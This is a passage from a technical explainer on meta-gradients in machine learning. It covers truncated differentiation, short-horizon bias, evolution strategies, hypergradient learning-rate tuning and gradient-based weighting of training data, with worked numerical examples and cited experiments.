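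The score also predicted how useful the gradients would be. When the outer loop altered training images to damage the model, it raised the validation loss more in the smoother setups. This is good evidence that developers can make a training run smooth enough for its meta-gradients to be useful, though it comes from one small classifier, and the score measures smoothness in only one direction at one point. People found the smoother setups by trial and error. They listed possible changes, trained models with each combination and kept the smoothest, so they searched over one set of design decisions before gradients became useful for another.

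### Differentiating through part of a run

Truncation avoids the long product of Jacobians by differentiating through only a short stretch of training. It also saves memory and lets the outer loop update the meta-parameters more often. The resulting gradient is biased because it leaves out the effects of earlier steps.

Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, analyse this error for meta-learning systems that learn starting weights. The exact calculation multiplies the validation gradient by a factor *I* − *ηH* for every training step, where *η* is the learning rate and *H* is the Hessian. Truncation keeps only the last few factors. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1 and ten steps, the full product is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The last three factors give 0.73, more than twice the correct value. Zhang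 and colleagues conclude that truncation is accurate only when it keeps the factors for almost every step.

The proposed method multiplies out the brackets and drops the high powers of the learning rate, which keeps some information from every step. For the one-weight model, the terms up to the third power are 1 − 1 + 0.45 − 0.12, or 0.33, close to the correct 0.35. The computer can also calculate many of the terms in parallel. But the dropped terms are small only if the learning rate is small enough for the curvature of the loss. At a learning rate of 2.5, the same four terms give about −1,618 instead of the correct 58. The method therefore makes truncation more accurate in stable runs but doesn't help in runs where the product explodes.

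An outer loop can often still work with a gradient of the wrong size, but a gradient with the wrong sign makes the model worse. Metz and colleagues showed this in 2018 by tuning the learning rate of Adam over 10,000 training steps, starting at 0.001, close to the best value. Gradients from early in the run pushed strongly towards a higher rate, and later ones pushed slightly towards a lower one. When gradients were computed over short stretches of the run, their sum tended to have the opposite sign to the true gradient, so the outer loop lowered the learning rate and the loss got worse. With stretches of 1,000 steps or more, the outer loop raised the rate and the loss improved.

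For some problems, differentiating through an intermediate number of steps works. In the 2021 robot experiment, Metz and colleagues found that differentiating through all 400 simulation steps failed completely, while with very short stretches the robot typically learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet. It learned to walk with a narrow range of intermediate lengths, but finding that range took trial and error, and any change to the system could shift it.

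### Why quick gains mislead the outer loop

Truncation usually also changes the outer loop's objective. If the outer loop tunes a learning rate using the loss ten steps later, even an exact gradient will move the rate towards the value that is best after ten steps. This favours settings that help soon but hurt by the end of training, a problem called short-horizon bias.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows where the bias comes from. Its loss is ½*u*² + ½ × 0.01*v*², a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training starts with a typical *u* of 1 and with *v* = 10, so each weight contributes 0.5 to the loss. Because each batch of data is a random sample, it puts the lowest point for *u* somewhere around zero, typically 1 away. A step with learning rate *α* then has these average effects:

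- *u*² changes to (1 − *α*)²*u*² + *α*².
- *v* changes to (1 − 0.01*α*)*v*.

A learning rate of 1 moves *u* to the lowest point for the current batch, which is no closer to zero on average than before. A rate of 0.5 averages out some of the noise and halves *u*². Since *v* hardly moves in one step at either rate, an outer loop that minimizes the loss after one step sets the rate to about 0.5. It lowers the rate to about a third at the next step, then a quarter, and so on. After 100 steps, *u* contributes almost nothing to the loss, but *v* is still about 9.5 and the total loss is about 0.46.

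Now suppose that the learning rate stays at 1 for 90 steps and then falls to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, reaching 1/11 at the last step. During the first 90 steps, *u* makes no progress, while *v* falls to about 4. The last ten steps remove most of the noise in *u*, and the final loss is about 0.12. An outer loop with a one-step horizon would never choose this schedule, because it gives a higher loss after the first step.

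*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied the same kind of problem with 1,000 weights, tuning both learning rate and momentum. Choosing these settings by looking one step ahead gave a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the final loss gave 4.25. The paper proved that looking one step ahead is optimal for plain gradient descent if the loss is equally steep and equally noisy in every direction. Earlier work had shown the same for training without noise. The bias arises only with both noise and uneven steepness, which neural network training usually has.

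They then tuned a learning-rate schedule for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The schedules tuned for 100 steps and for 20,000 steps had decay rates that differed by more than a hundredfold. After 20,000 steps of training, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step schedule.

Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop more compute than would be practical, so that poor optimization couldn't explain the result. They warn that a weak outer optimizer may do better by accident, because it gets stuck near reasonable settings before it reaches the short-term optimum. Improving that optimizer would then make the trained model worse. To remove the noise, they also tried using a single batch for each five-step lookahead. This caused the opposite failure, with learning rates so high that training became unstable. They suggest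 that larger batches, or optimizers that even out steepness across directions, might reduce the bias.

Choosing training data also seems to require long horizons. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* sets data weights using segments that usually cover 5% to 10% of a run, and updates the weights after each segment. Shortening the segments to only a few steps "significantly harms" the method. In a test with 30,000 examples, where a full run took 234 steps, the researchers compared differentiating through the whole run with differentiating through one step at a time. After at least four complete training runs, the whole-run method gave the best available trade-off between compute and test loss. The researchers suggest that very short segments may partly explain why earlier attempts at data weighting gave disappointing results. The experiments don't isolate why short segments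 do worse, but short-horizon bias would have this effect, since the benefit of training on an example may appear only later.

Differentiating through only a few steps can still work if the inner loop is also short. *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that generates videos for a robot controller to practise in. Its inner loop is a single controller update, and it truncates differentiation to two steps. Across five robot simulators, this raised the average success rate by 13.1 percentage points over a method that trains the video model to predict pixels. The convergence proof assumes that the truncation error shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step, which is reasonable for stable systems but rules out the growing products that cause chaos.

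### Estimating a slope without backpropagation

A different approach is to stop differentiating through training altogether. Evolution strategies estimate which way to move by making random changes to the meta-parameters, training with them and comparing the results. To compute one estimate:

1. Draw a random list of changes, *ε*, with one entry for each meta-parameter. Each entry comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*.
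2. Train one model with *z* + *ε* and another with *z* − *ε*, and measure both validation losses.
3. Multiply *ε* by the difference between the losses.
4. Repeat with new random changes, add up the results and divide by *Nσ*², where *N* is the number of models trained.

As a formula, the estimate is

*g* = (1/*Nσ*²) × sum over pairs of *ε* × [*F*(*z* + *ε*) − *F*(*z* − *ε*)].

Suppose the one-weight model has a learning rate of 0.1, *σ* is 0.02, and the random change is also 0.02. The final loss is 0.039 at a learning rate of 0.12 and 0.094 at 0.08, which gives an estimate of −1.39. The true derivative is −1.35.

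On average, the evolution-strategies estimate equals the gradient of a blurred version of the loss, in which each value is replaced by the average of those around it. Blurring is useful when the loss is jagged. *Gradients are Not All You Need* illustrates this with a wide bowl covered in small ripples, 0.1 sin(*xw*/π) + (*x*/10)² + 0.1, where a larger *w* packs the ripples closer together. With *w* = 1,000, the ripples are 0.1 high but have slopes of up to 32, while the bowl has a slope of 0.1 at *x* = 5. Backpropagation correctly returns the sum of the two slopes, which comes almost entirely from the ripples. Evolution strategies use random changes that span many ripples, here with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the ripples average out and the estimate reflects the slope of the bowl. Increasing *w* raises the variance of the backpropagated gradient but not that of the evolution-strategies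 estimate.

In 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues trained a learned optimizer with about 1,000 weights and estimated the gradient of the blurred loss using both backpropagation and evolution strategies. At first, the variance of the backpropagated estimate was about 100,000 times lower than that of the evolution-strategies estimate. As the optimizer improved, it became about 10²⁰ times higher, while the variance of the evolution-strategies estimate stayed constant. They then combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The combination was more stable and produced better optimizers than either estimate alone.

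Evolution strategies need only the final loss, so they also work where no derivative exists. The outer loop can directly optimize accuracy, which changes in jumps as individual predictions become right or wrong, or adjust whole-number settings such as layer width. Different computers can also train the models in parallel. But every estimate requires complete training runs, and cutting those runs short brings back short-horizon bias.

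### Remembering earlier changes

Persistent evolution strategies remove this bias while still updating the meta-parameters after every short segment. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Start *N* copies of the training run. Give each copy a running total, *ξ*, which begins at zero.
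2. For the next segment of *K* steps, draw a new random change *ε* for each pair of copies. One copy uses *ε* and its partner uses −*ε*.
3. Train each copy for *K* steps with its altered meta-parameters, and measure its loss *L* over that segment.
4. Add the copy's latest change to its running total.
5. Average *ξ* × *L*/*σ*² over all the copies, and use the result to update the meta-parameters.
6. Continue each copy from its current weights, keeping its running total, and return to step 2.

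The ordinary truncated version multiplies the loss by only the latest perturbation and starts every segment from shared weights, so it misses how a high learning rate in the first segment affects the loss in the fifth. In the persistent version, copies that had higher learning rates in the first segment carry the resulting weights and a record of the perturbation into the fifth. If their losses are lower in the fifth segment, the estimate reflects the benefit of the earlier perturbation. A developer who cares only about the final loss can replace each segment's loss with the change in loss over that segment, since these changes add up to the total change.

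Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for the blurred loss. But updating the meta-parameters during the run introduces a small error, because each copy's weights partly reflect older settings. Keeping the updates small limits this error.

The first test of persistent evolution strategies was a one-parameter problem designed so that short segments give a gradient with the wrong sign. Truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 and 10 steps and moved in the right direction only with 100. Persistent evolution strategies with 1,000 copies did almost as well as the exact gradient. The second test was to tune a learning-rate schedule whose loss surface had many small dips. Optimization with the exact gradient got stuck in one of them. Ordinary truncated evolution strategies avoided them but had short-horizon bias, and the persistent version found a much better schedule.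 It also found the right schedule for a 5,000-step digit-classification run, using segments of only 10 or 100 steps.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, where they train learned optimizers in segments of 50 steps. They point out that an unbiased estimate doesn't ensure that the outer loop gets enough data from the later stages of training. If every inner run restarts from random weights, the outer loop keeps using compute on the early steps, which the optimizer soon handles well. Later steps are more likely to diverge, producing large meta-gradients that can disrupt the outer loop for many updates. To address these problems, they save the state with the lowest loss from a run and sometimes start the next run there.

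### The price of random estimates

Evolution strategies lose much of the advantage of having a gradient, because their noise grows with the number of meta-parameters. A random change to a thousand meta-parameters has, on average, only a thousandth of its squared length along the gradient, and the rest adds noise.

If the loss changes linearly with the *P* meta-parameters and the run has a single segment, the formula of Vicol and colleagues gives a variance of (*P* + 1) times the squared length of the true gradient for one pair of runs. Averaging several pairs divides the variance by the number of pairs, so reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes *P* + 1 pairs. That is 6 training runs for two meta-parameters and about 2,000 for 1,000, while an exact meta-gradient takes the compute of about three to five runs. If each of the 155,577 training examples in the largest human-labelled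 dataset of *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* had its own weight, a single gradient of this quality would take more than 311,000 runs.

The outer loop could use noisier estimates and let the errors cancel out over more steps, but each step would have to be much smaller. On a smooth loss, the guaranteed progress from a step based on one pair is about *P* + 2 times smaller than from a step along the exact gradient. As with finite differences, the underlying problem is that each trained model supplies only one number, its loss, while the gradient contains *P* numbers.

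Dividing the run into segments can raise or lower the variance. If the gradient is similar in every segment, using more segments lowers the variance, because each copy tries many different changes. If the gradients are unrelated, the variance grows with both the number of segments and the number of meta-parameters. Vicol and colleagues measured the variance for a tiny language model processing 10,000 characters. As they increased the number of segments from 1 to 10,000, the variance fell at first and then rose steadily.

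Even in a chaotic run, backpropagation is reliable over short stretches, so it can supply part of the gradient. Vicol and colleagues used it for the latest segment of training and used random changes only for the effects of earlier segments. This cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 in the same language model, but the method requires a loss that has a derivative. Even with a hundredfold reduction, the data-weighting example would still need about 3,000 training runs per gradient.

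## Tuning learning rates and other hyperparameters by gradient

The meta-gradient that takes the least compute measures the effect of a hyperparameter over only one training step. It needs little extra memory and avoids the long products that explode in chaotic runs, but it is prone to short-horizon bias. Researchers have used it mainly to adjust the learning rate while a model trains.

### Adjusting the rate after every step

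Let *g*(0) be the gradient of the training loss at the starting weights, *θ*₀. One step of gradient descent gives *θ*₁ = *θ*₀ − *η* × *g*(0), so raising the learning rate *η* slightly moves *θ*₁ further in the direction −*g*(0). To find the effect on the loss, we multiply that movement by the gradient at the new weights, *g*(1):

d*L*(*θ*₁)/d*η* = −*g*(1) · *g*(0).

The dot product on the right multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. It is positive if the gradients point in similar directions, and a slightly longer step would then have lowered the loss further. It is negative if they point in opposing directions, which means the step went too far. Hypergradient descent therefore adds a multiple of the dot product to the learning rate:

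new *η* = *η* + *κ* × [*g*(1) · *g*(0)],

where *κ* is the outer learning rate. The next training step uses the new *η*, on the assumption that the best rate changes little between steps.

For the loss ½*θ*², with *θ*₀ = 1, *η* = 0.1 and *κ* = 0.01, the first gradient is 1, so the weight moves to 0.9, where the gradient is 0.9. The dot product of the two gradients is 0.9, so the learning rate rises to 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.109. The second step takes the weight to 0.802 instead of 0.81. With *κ* = 10, the learning rate would have jumped to 9.1 and the second step would have moved the weight to −7.3. Someone therefore still has to choose the outer rate *κ* sensibly.

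Training already computes both gradients, so the method adds only a dot product and a stored copy of the previous gradient, which takes 4 GB for a model with a billion weights.

Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues named the method in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017), but they credit Almeida and colleagues with finding the same rule in 1998. Jacobs proposed a related method in 1988, which adjusted learning rates by checking whether the current gradient had the same sign as an average of earlier ones. Sutton worked on a similar method in 1992, and Bengio proposed in 2000 that gradient descent could tune hyperparameters in general.

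Baydin and colleagues tested the rule on three image classifiers. When they trained on handwritten digits with plain gradient descent, the learning rate climbed from 0.001 to about 0.05 and then fell towards zero. The models reached lower losses than with a fixed rate of 0.001, but the fiftyfold rise suggests 0.001 was a poor choice. With Adam, the rate never rose by more than 17%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the Adam version lowered the training loss but not the validation loss.

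Baydin and colleagues suggest that the learning rate fell late in training because the method was adapting to the problem. But short-horizon bias would also lower the rate, and the comparison with a fixed, untuned rate can't separate the two explanations.

In their grid search, a good outer rate made the starting learning rate matter much less. But the good outer rates they used varied enormously, from 0.001 with plain gradient descent to 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ with Adam. The rule is also sensitive to the scale of the loss, because doubling the loss doubles both gradients and quadruples their dot product. Another version of the rule divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients and changes the learning rate by a percentage. With an outer rate of 0.02, each step changes the learning rate by at most 2%.

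### Tuning the tuner

If gradient descent can tune the learning rate, it can also tune the outer rate, which is the step size used to update the learning rate. Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer*, made this practical by using automatic differentiation to derive the formulas. After each step, ordinary training software disconnects the weights from the computation that produced them, so backpropagation stops at the current weights. Chandra and colleagues keep the link from the weights to the hyperparameters used in the latest update and cut everything earlier. Backpropagation then returns derivatives for the learning rate and momentum coefficients along with the usual gradient. A second optimizer uses these derivatives to update the hyperparameters, a third can tune the second, and so on.

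A single extra level often helped. On handwritten digits, it cut the test error of plain gradient descent from 9.0% to 4.8% and that of Adam from 4.7% to about 3%. In a harder test, Chandra and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. The extra level learned a schedule similar to one that experts had designed by hand, which divides the learning rate by ten at two points, and it matched that schedule's final loss. For a small language model trained on Tolstoy, the extra level did about as well as an expert's learning rate, and it partly made up for a rate that was 20 times too low.

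In experiments for the first version of the paper, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) found that each added level cut sensitivity to the starting values about tenfold, until the benefit levelled off after five or six levels. Each level adds 1% to 2% to the running time.

The regress still requires human judgement. If the initial learning rate is far too high, training diverges before the upper levels can correct it. The upper levels can also cause divergence, so Chandra and colleagues chose those levels' step sizes by hand for the 2022 experiments. They used one set of values when the initial learning rate was 0.0001 or lower, and much smaller values when it was 0.001 or higher. Someone applying this method to a new model would already need a rough idea of which learning rates are too low.

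Adding levels also leaves the objective unchanged. Each level is still adjusted to lower the loss after the next step, so a taller tower may just be more effective at optimizing the short-sighted objective that Wu and colleagues warned about. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this bias but cite encouraging results by Lichtarge and colleagues on large models that turn one sequence of text into another.

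### Why the method can look as if it is failing

For 25 years, hypergradient descent had little theory behind it and a reputation for instability. Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, explained its successes and failures by treating the choice of learning rate as an online learning problem, in which a method must make each choice before seeing how well it works.

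They score each training step by the change in loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. Hypergradient descent, with the dot product divided by that same squared length, is gradient descent on this score. Regret is the total shortfall compared with the best fixed learning rate chosen in hindsight. Standard results then show that it grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

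For a version that never lets the loss rise, Chu and colleagues prove that after *K* steps

loss − lowest possible loss ≤ Δ² / [*K* × (*γ* − *R*/*K*)],

where Δ measures the distance to the solution, *γ* is the average progress with the best fixed rate, and *R* is the regret. The bound applies once *γ* exceeds *R*/*K*. Before that, the method is still learning which rates work, and without a safeguard the loss can soar. In one simple problem it reached 10³⁰ before falling quickly. Most users would have stopped the run long before then.

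The one-weight model shows a mild case. With an initial learning rate of 2.5 and an outer rate of 0.01, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 15 in five steps. By then, large negative dot products have pulled the learning rate below 2. After nine steps the loss is below its starting value, whereas with a fixed rate of 2.5 it would keep growing.

The safeguard skips any weight update that would raise the loss, while still updating the learning rate. This removes the spike but does not shorten the learning phase. Chu and colleagues shortened it by using AdaGrad, an adaptive optimizer, to update the learning rate.

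After the learning phase, progress can accelerate. In the one-weight model, dividing the dot product by the squared gradient, with an outer rate of 0.5, raises the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.55, then 0.775, then 0.8875. The ideal rate is 1, which reaches the minimum in a single step. After four steps the weight is about 0.01, compared with 0.66 at a fixed rate of 0.1. Each step removes a larger share of the remaining error than the last. Chu and colleagues prove that the same acceleration occurs near the solution of problems with many weights, if the method can learn a full matrix of learning rates. The ideal matrix is the inverse of the Hessian.

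The practical version of the method learns one rate per weight plus a momentum coefficient. The researchers tested it on 66 problems in which a simple model learns to classify data, and counted a problem as solved if the gradient became tiny within 1,000 gradient evaluations. The method solved 53, compared with 37 for Adam and 7 for plain gradient descent. BFGS, an established method that needs much more memory, solved 58. The comparison with Adam somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers tried 20 combinations of its outer rates but only six learning rates for Adam.

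Both the theory and the tests cover only convex problems, whose loss has no separate valleys, and only training that uses all the data at every step. Neural network training meets neither condition. The safeguard depends on detecting whether an update raised the loss, which would be hard to tell from small random batches. Full-data training also removes the noise that causes short-horizon bias, so the theory cannot show that the method chooses good learning rates when that bias is present.

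### Tuning millions of settings at once

The main advantage of a gradient is that it can tune many hyperparameters at once, and the learning rate is only a single number. Lorraine and colleagues tested this advantage with implicit differentiation, which cannot tune learning rates but can tune regularization, the penalties and random disruptions that discourage a model from memorizing its training data. They trained a language model on a small collection of text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better.

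| Method | Settings tuned | Test perplexity | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 7 | 94.58 | 100,000 |
| Random search | 7 | 81.46 | 100,000 |
| Bayesian optimization | 7 | 69.29 | 100,000 |
| No tuning, new starting values | 0 | 71.91 | 18,500 |
| Implicit differentiation | 7 | 66.40 | 18,500 |
| Implicit differentiation | 1,691,951 | 66.14 | 18,500 |

Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier trials to predict which settings to try next, was the best gradient-free method. Implicit differentiation beat it in less than a fifth of the time. Some of the lead came from better starting values, since the untuned model already beat grid search and random search.

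The last two rows are the most relevant to the case for using gradients. Tuning nearly 1.7 million settings took no longer than tuning seven, but the extra settings lowered perplexity by only 0.26.

When validation data is scarce, extra hyperparameters can overfit it. Lorraine and colleagues gave every weight of an image classifier its own penalty, more than 50 million in all, and used 50 training images and 50 validation images. The tuned model classified all 100 correctly but did much worse on new images. Likewise, the courier firm needed only one penalty to fit its one validation delivery perfectly.

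Developers often set aside about 10% of their data for validation. In a test with a simple digit classifier, Lorraine and colleagues found that this was enough to tune one penalty, but that tuning a separate penalty for each weight required a much larger share. Retraining the model on all the data with the tuned penalties then became important, because the first run had used far fewer training examples. With gradients, compute no longer limits how many settings developers can tune, but the amount of validation data still does.

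### A schedule found by differentiating whole runs

Exact meta-gradients can tune the learning rate for performance at the end of training instead of after the next step. Engstrom and colleagues did this with REPLAY for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They defined the schedule by the learning rates at evenly spaced points in training, interpolated linearly between them, and started with the same rate at every point. At each outer step, they raised or lowered each rate by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its derivative.

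After 50 outer steps, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search. The grid contained schedules that rise to a peak and then fall, with different starting rates, peaks, final rates and peak times. Even at several training runs' worth of compute per outer step, this takes much less compute than the grid search. But a developer with enough machines can run the whole grid at once, while the outer steps must run in sequence.

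The result shows that gradients can find a good schedule from a bad start without anyone specifying its general shape, but not that they are the best method for doing so. A more selective search over the grid's four numbers would probably also need far fewer than 1,000 runs, and Engstrom and colleagues advise against using meta-gradients to tune a few well-studied settings. They suggest trying them on larger, less familiar sets, such as separate learning rates for each layer of a language model.

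### How large training runs set the learning rate

Developers mostly choose the learning rate for the largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this, neither of which uses meta-gradients.

The first is transfer, usually based on maximal update parametrization. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. A unit with 2,000 inputs adds up the effects of twice as many of these changes as a unit with 1,000, so the same learning rate can change the output of a wider layer much more. Maximal update parametrization corrects for this by adjusting the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width, for example by halving the rate for the inner layers when the width doubles. Developers can then find a good learning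 rate on a narrow model and use the rule to convert it for a wide one. Later versions of the rule also cover depth and the amount of training data.

The other approach is to fit a formula to many small runs. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tried learning rates from a list of seven. For each model, the loss was close to a parabola when they plotted it against the logarithm of the learning rate, so a few trials were enough to locate the minimum. They then fitted a rule for the best rate:

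best *η* ∝ *N*^−0.22 × *D*^−0.35,

where *N* is the model's size and *D* the amount of training data. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%.

They compared the two approaches by training models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, models trained with the fitted rate scored better than those trained with the transferred rate on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. This is one group's result with one family of models, but the training runs were much larger than those in any of the hypergradient experiments above.

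If all four small models ran at all seven rates, the search to fit the formula took nearly as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run. But developers can reuse the formula for other runs, and the search still takes less compute than a single exact meta-gradient for the large model.

People also still design the schedules. The standard schedule used to lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, which required developers to fix the length of the run in advance. Zhou and colleagues report that developers of mainstream large runs have recently adopted a warmup-stable-decay schedule instead. The rate rises briefly, stays constant for weeks or months, and falls when the developers decide to finish. Companies rarely publish every setting of their largest models, so this picture is incomplete.

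Schedule-free methods would also remove the final decay. They use a constant learning rate, which someone still has to choose, and average the weights over many steps to cancel much of the noise. In the two-weight example used to discuss short-horizon bias, keeping the rate at 1 for all 100 steps and averaging the last ten sets of weights gives a loss of about 0.12, the same as lowering the rate over those ten steps.

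Learning-rate-free methods try to avoid that choice too. For some convex problems, theory gives the best rate in terms of the distance between the starting weights and the solution. Nobody knows this distance in advance, but a method can estimate it from how far the weights have already moved. In 2017, Baydin and colleagues noted that an early learning-rate-free method, from 2013, had not spread widely. Neither of the approaches Zhou and colleagues describe for large runs relies on such methods.

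A less ambitious option is an optimizer that tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate. *FlexGrad* (2026) presents one that trained a language model with 120 million parameters stably at much higher learning rates than AdamW, a common variant of Adam. With a billion parameters, it reached essentially the same loss as AdamW, but the researchers still tuned both optimizers' learning rates with a grid search.

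A gradient can save little work when there is only one learning rate to choose and the loss follows a simple curve. Meta-gradients would have a clearer advantage if large models needed many different learning rates, a possibility Engstrom and colleagues proposed to investigate. Zhou and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea by searching for separate rates for four parts of their models, including the input layer and the inner layers. The best separate rates were close to the best single rate, and training the 4-billion-parameter model both ways produced almost indistinguishable loss curves.

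## Choosing training data by gradient

Choosing training data involves a separate decision about every example, and there may be millions. Meta-gradients suit this task because the computation they need hardly grows with the number of choices. According to *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), most developers still filter data with hand-written rules, such as dropping pages with too many symbols, and tune the proportions of large sources by hand.

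### One weight per example

With a continuous weight for each example, the inner loop minimizes a weighted sum of losses. If ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example and *p*₁ is its weight, the sum is

*L* = *p*₁ℓ₁ + *p*₂ℓ₂ + … + *p*ₙℓₙ.

The courier firm has two training deliveries, with weights *p*₁ and *p*₂. Full training gives *w* = (2*p*₁ + 10*p*₂)/(*p*₁ + 4*p*₂), which is 2.4 when both weights are 1. At that point, raising *p*₁ lowers *w* by 0.08 per unit, and raising *p*₂ increases it equally. The validation loss rises by 7.2 per unit of *w*, so the meta-gradient is −0.576 for *p*₁ and +0.576 for *p*₂. An outer step of size 0.5 changes the weights to 1.29 and 0.71 and cuts the validation loss from 1.44 to 1.07.

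With a large dataset, the procedure is the same:

1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Train the model for a whole run or a segment of one.
3. Measure the loss on a target set, a small collection of examples of what the model should do well, and differentiate it with respect to every weight.
4. Raise the weights with negative derivatives and lower those with positive ones, keeping them all at zero or above.
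5. Return to step 2.

Over a single step of plain gradient descent, the derivative of the target loss with respect to an example's weight is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the target set's gradient. An example therefore gains weight if training on it moves the model in a direction that lowers the target loss. Differentiating through more steps also includes the example's effects on later steps.

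If the courier firm kept going, *p*₂ would shrink towards zero, because the 1 kg delivery alone gives *w* = 2, which fits the validation delivery perfectly. The firm would end up ignoring half its training data to fit one validation delivery.

### What weighting individual examples achieves

Engstrom and colleagues used this approach in DataComp-small, a competition that supplies a pool of captioned images and a fixed recipe for training a model to match images with captions. Entrants choose only the data, and the score is the model's average result on 38 tests. The recipe needs whole copies of each example, so the researchers kept the counts whole and added a continuous weight for every example at one step of the run. The derivative with respect to each weight estimated the effect of adding another copy of that example. At each outer step, they selected a random portion of the examples and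 added or removed one copy of each, depending on the sign of its derivative.

Training on the whole pool scored 0.13, the previous leader scored 0.18 and the meta-gradient method scored 0.22. Its gain over the whole pool was nearly twice the previous leader's, and it took the lead after only a few outer steps. However, its target set came from spare examples of the competition's test tasks, so it was optimizing for the kinds of test it would face.

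The method produced smaller gains when it was used to choose data for teaching Gemma-2B to follow instructions. Accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7%, while an earlier selection method called LESS made no difference. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS. The method fitted 270,679 counts to a handful of target examples and showed signs of overfitting them. Reversing the sign of the same gradient can reveal how to make data damaging. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images this way cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%.

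*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights the data for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one of which somebody preferred. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the preferred response, so a model that always gives each response 50% has a loss of 0.693.

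The training pool contained 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The target set contained 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and coding, which came from qualified annotators or had answers checked for correctness. The researchers differentiated through a tenth of a training run at a time.

Weighting reduced the loss on held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs to 0.578, about 15% lower than unweighted training. The next-best method was TRAK, which estimates each example's influence on the target loss and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It reached 0.619 by keeping 90% of the pool. The geometric mean probability of the preferred response was therefore about 56% with weighting and 54% with TRAK. That gain is modest, but weighting also beat every selection method on three smaller pools, lowering the loss by a further 0.025 to 0.033.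 With a pool of about 77,000 pairs, weighting needed 58 GPU-hours to reach a lower loss than every method that used less compute.

Weighting also helped combine good data with doubtful data. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to label 110,000 pairs. Its labels matched people's only 68% of the time, and adding these pairs to 45,000 human-labelled ones did not improve a reward model trained without weights. With learned weights, a model trained on the combined data beat one trained on the human-labelled pairs alone.

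### Rules that can score new data

A list of weights does not cover examples added later, so the same researchers also learned a rule that computes a weight from an example's content. A separate, fixed model converts the prompt and the two responses into 4,608 numbers. The rule multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a function that keeps the weight positive. The outer loop adjusts only the 4,608 coefficients and the constant, however large the dataset is. On pools of about 45,000 pairs, the rule did about as well as a separate weight for each example.

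DataRater uses a more flexible rule, a neural network with 50 million parameters that scores passages of text. Within each batch, a softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Calian and colleagues trained the network alongside eight language models of 400 million parameters each. They differentiated through two updates at a time and averaged the resulting changes across the eight models. The target set was held-out text from the same dataset, so the goal was to learn that dataset faster. When training new models, they discarded the lowest-scoring part of each batch.

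The benefit depended on how clean the dataset already was. C4 is a heavily filtered collection of web text, C4/noclean is a less filtered version, and the Pile is the least filtered of the three. The results below are for models with one billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short descriptions.

| Dataset | Share discarded | HellaSwag, all data | HellaSwag, filtered data |
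|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| C4 | 10% | 50.3% | 50.8% |

In the best case, filtering saved 46.6% of the compute needed to match a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, after subtracting the compute used to score the text. Training DataRater itself took 58.4% as much compute as training one such model, so at that rate the savings would exceed this by the second model. The passages it scored lowest included garbled characters, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and private encryption keys. A person could have written filters for many of these, but DataRater learned to score them low without hand-written rules.

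Calian and colleagues also tried differentiating through one, four and eight updates, and found that two worked about as well as more. Two things could explain the apparent conflict with the evidence that very short segments are harmful. Even eight updates is a tiny part of a 30,000-step run for a model with 400 million parameters, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from much longer segments. Garbled text may also be bad to train on at every stage, in which case a short horizon would be enough to detect it.

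### Goals that make poor training losses

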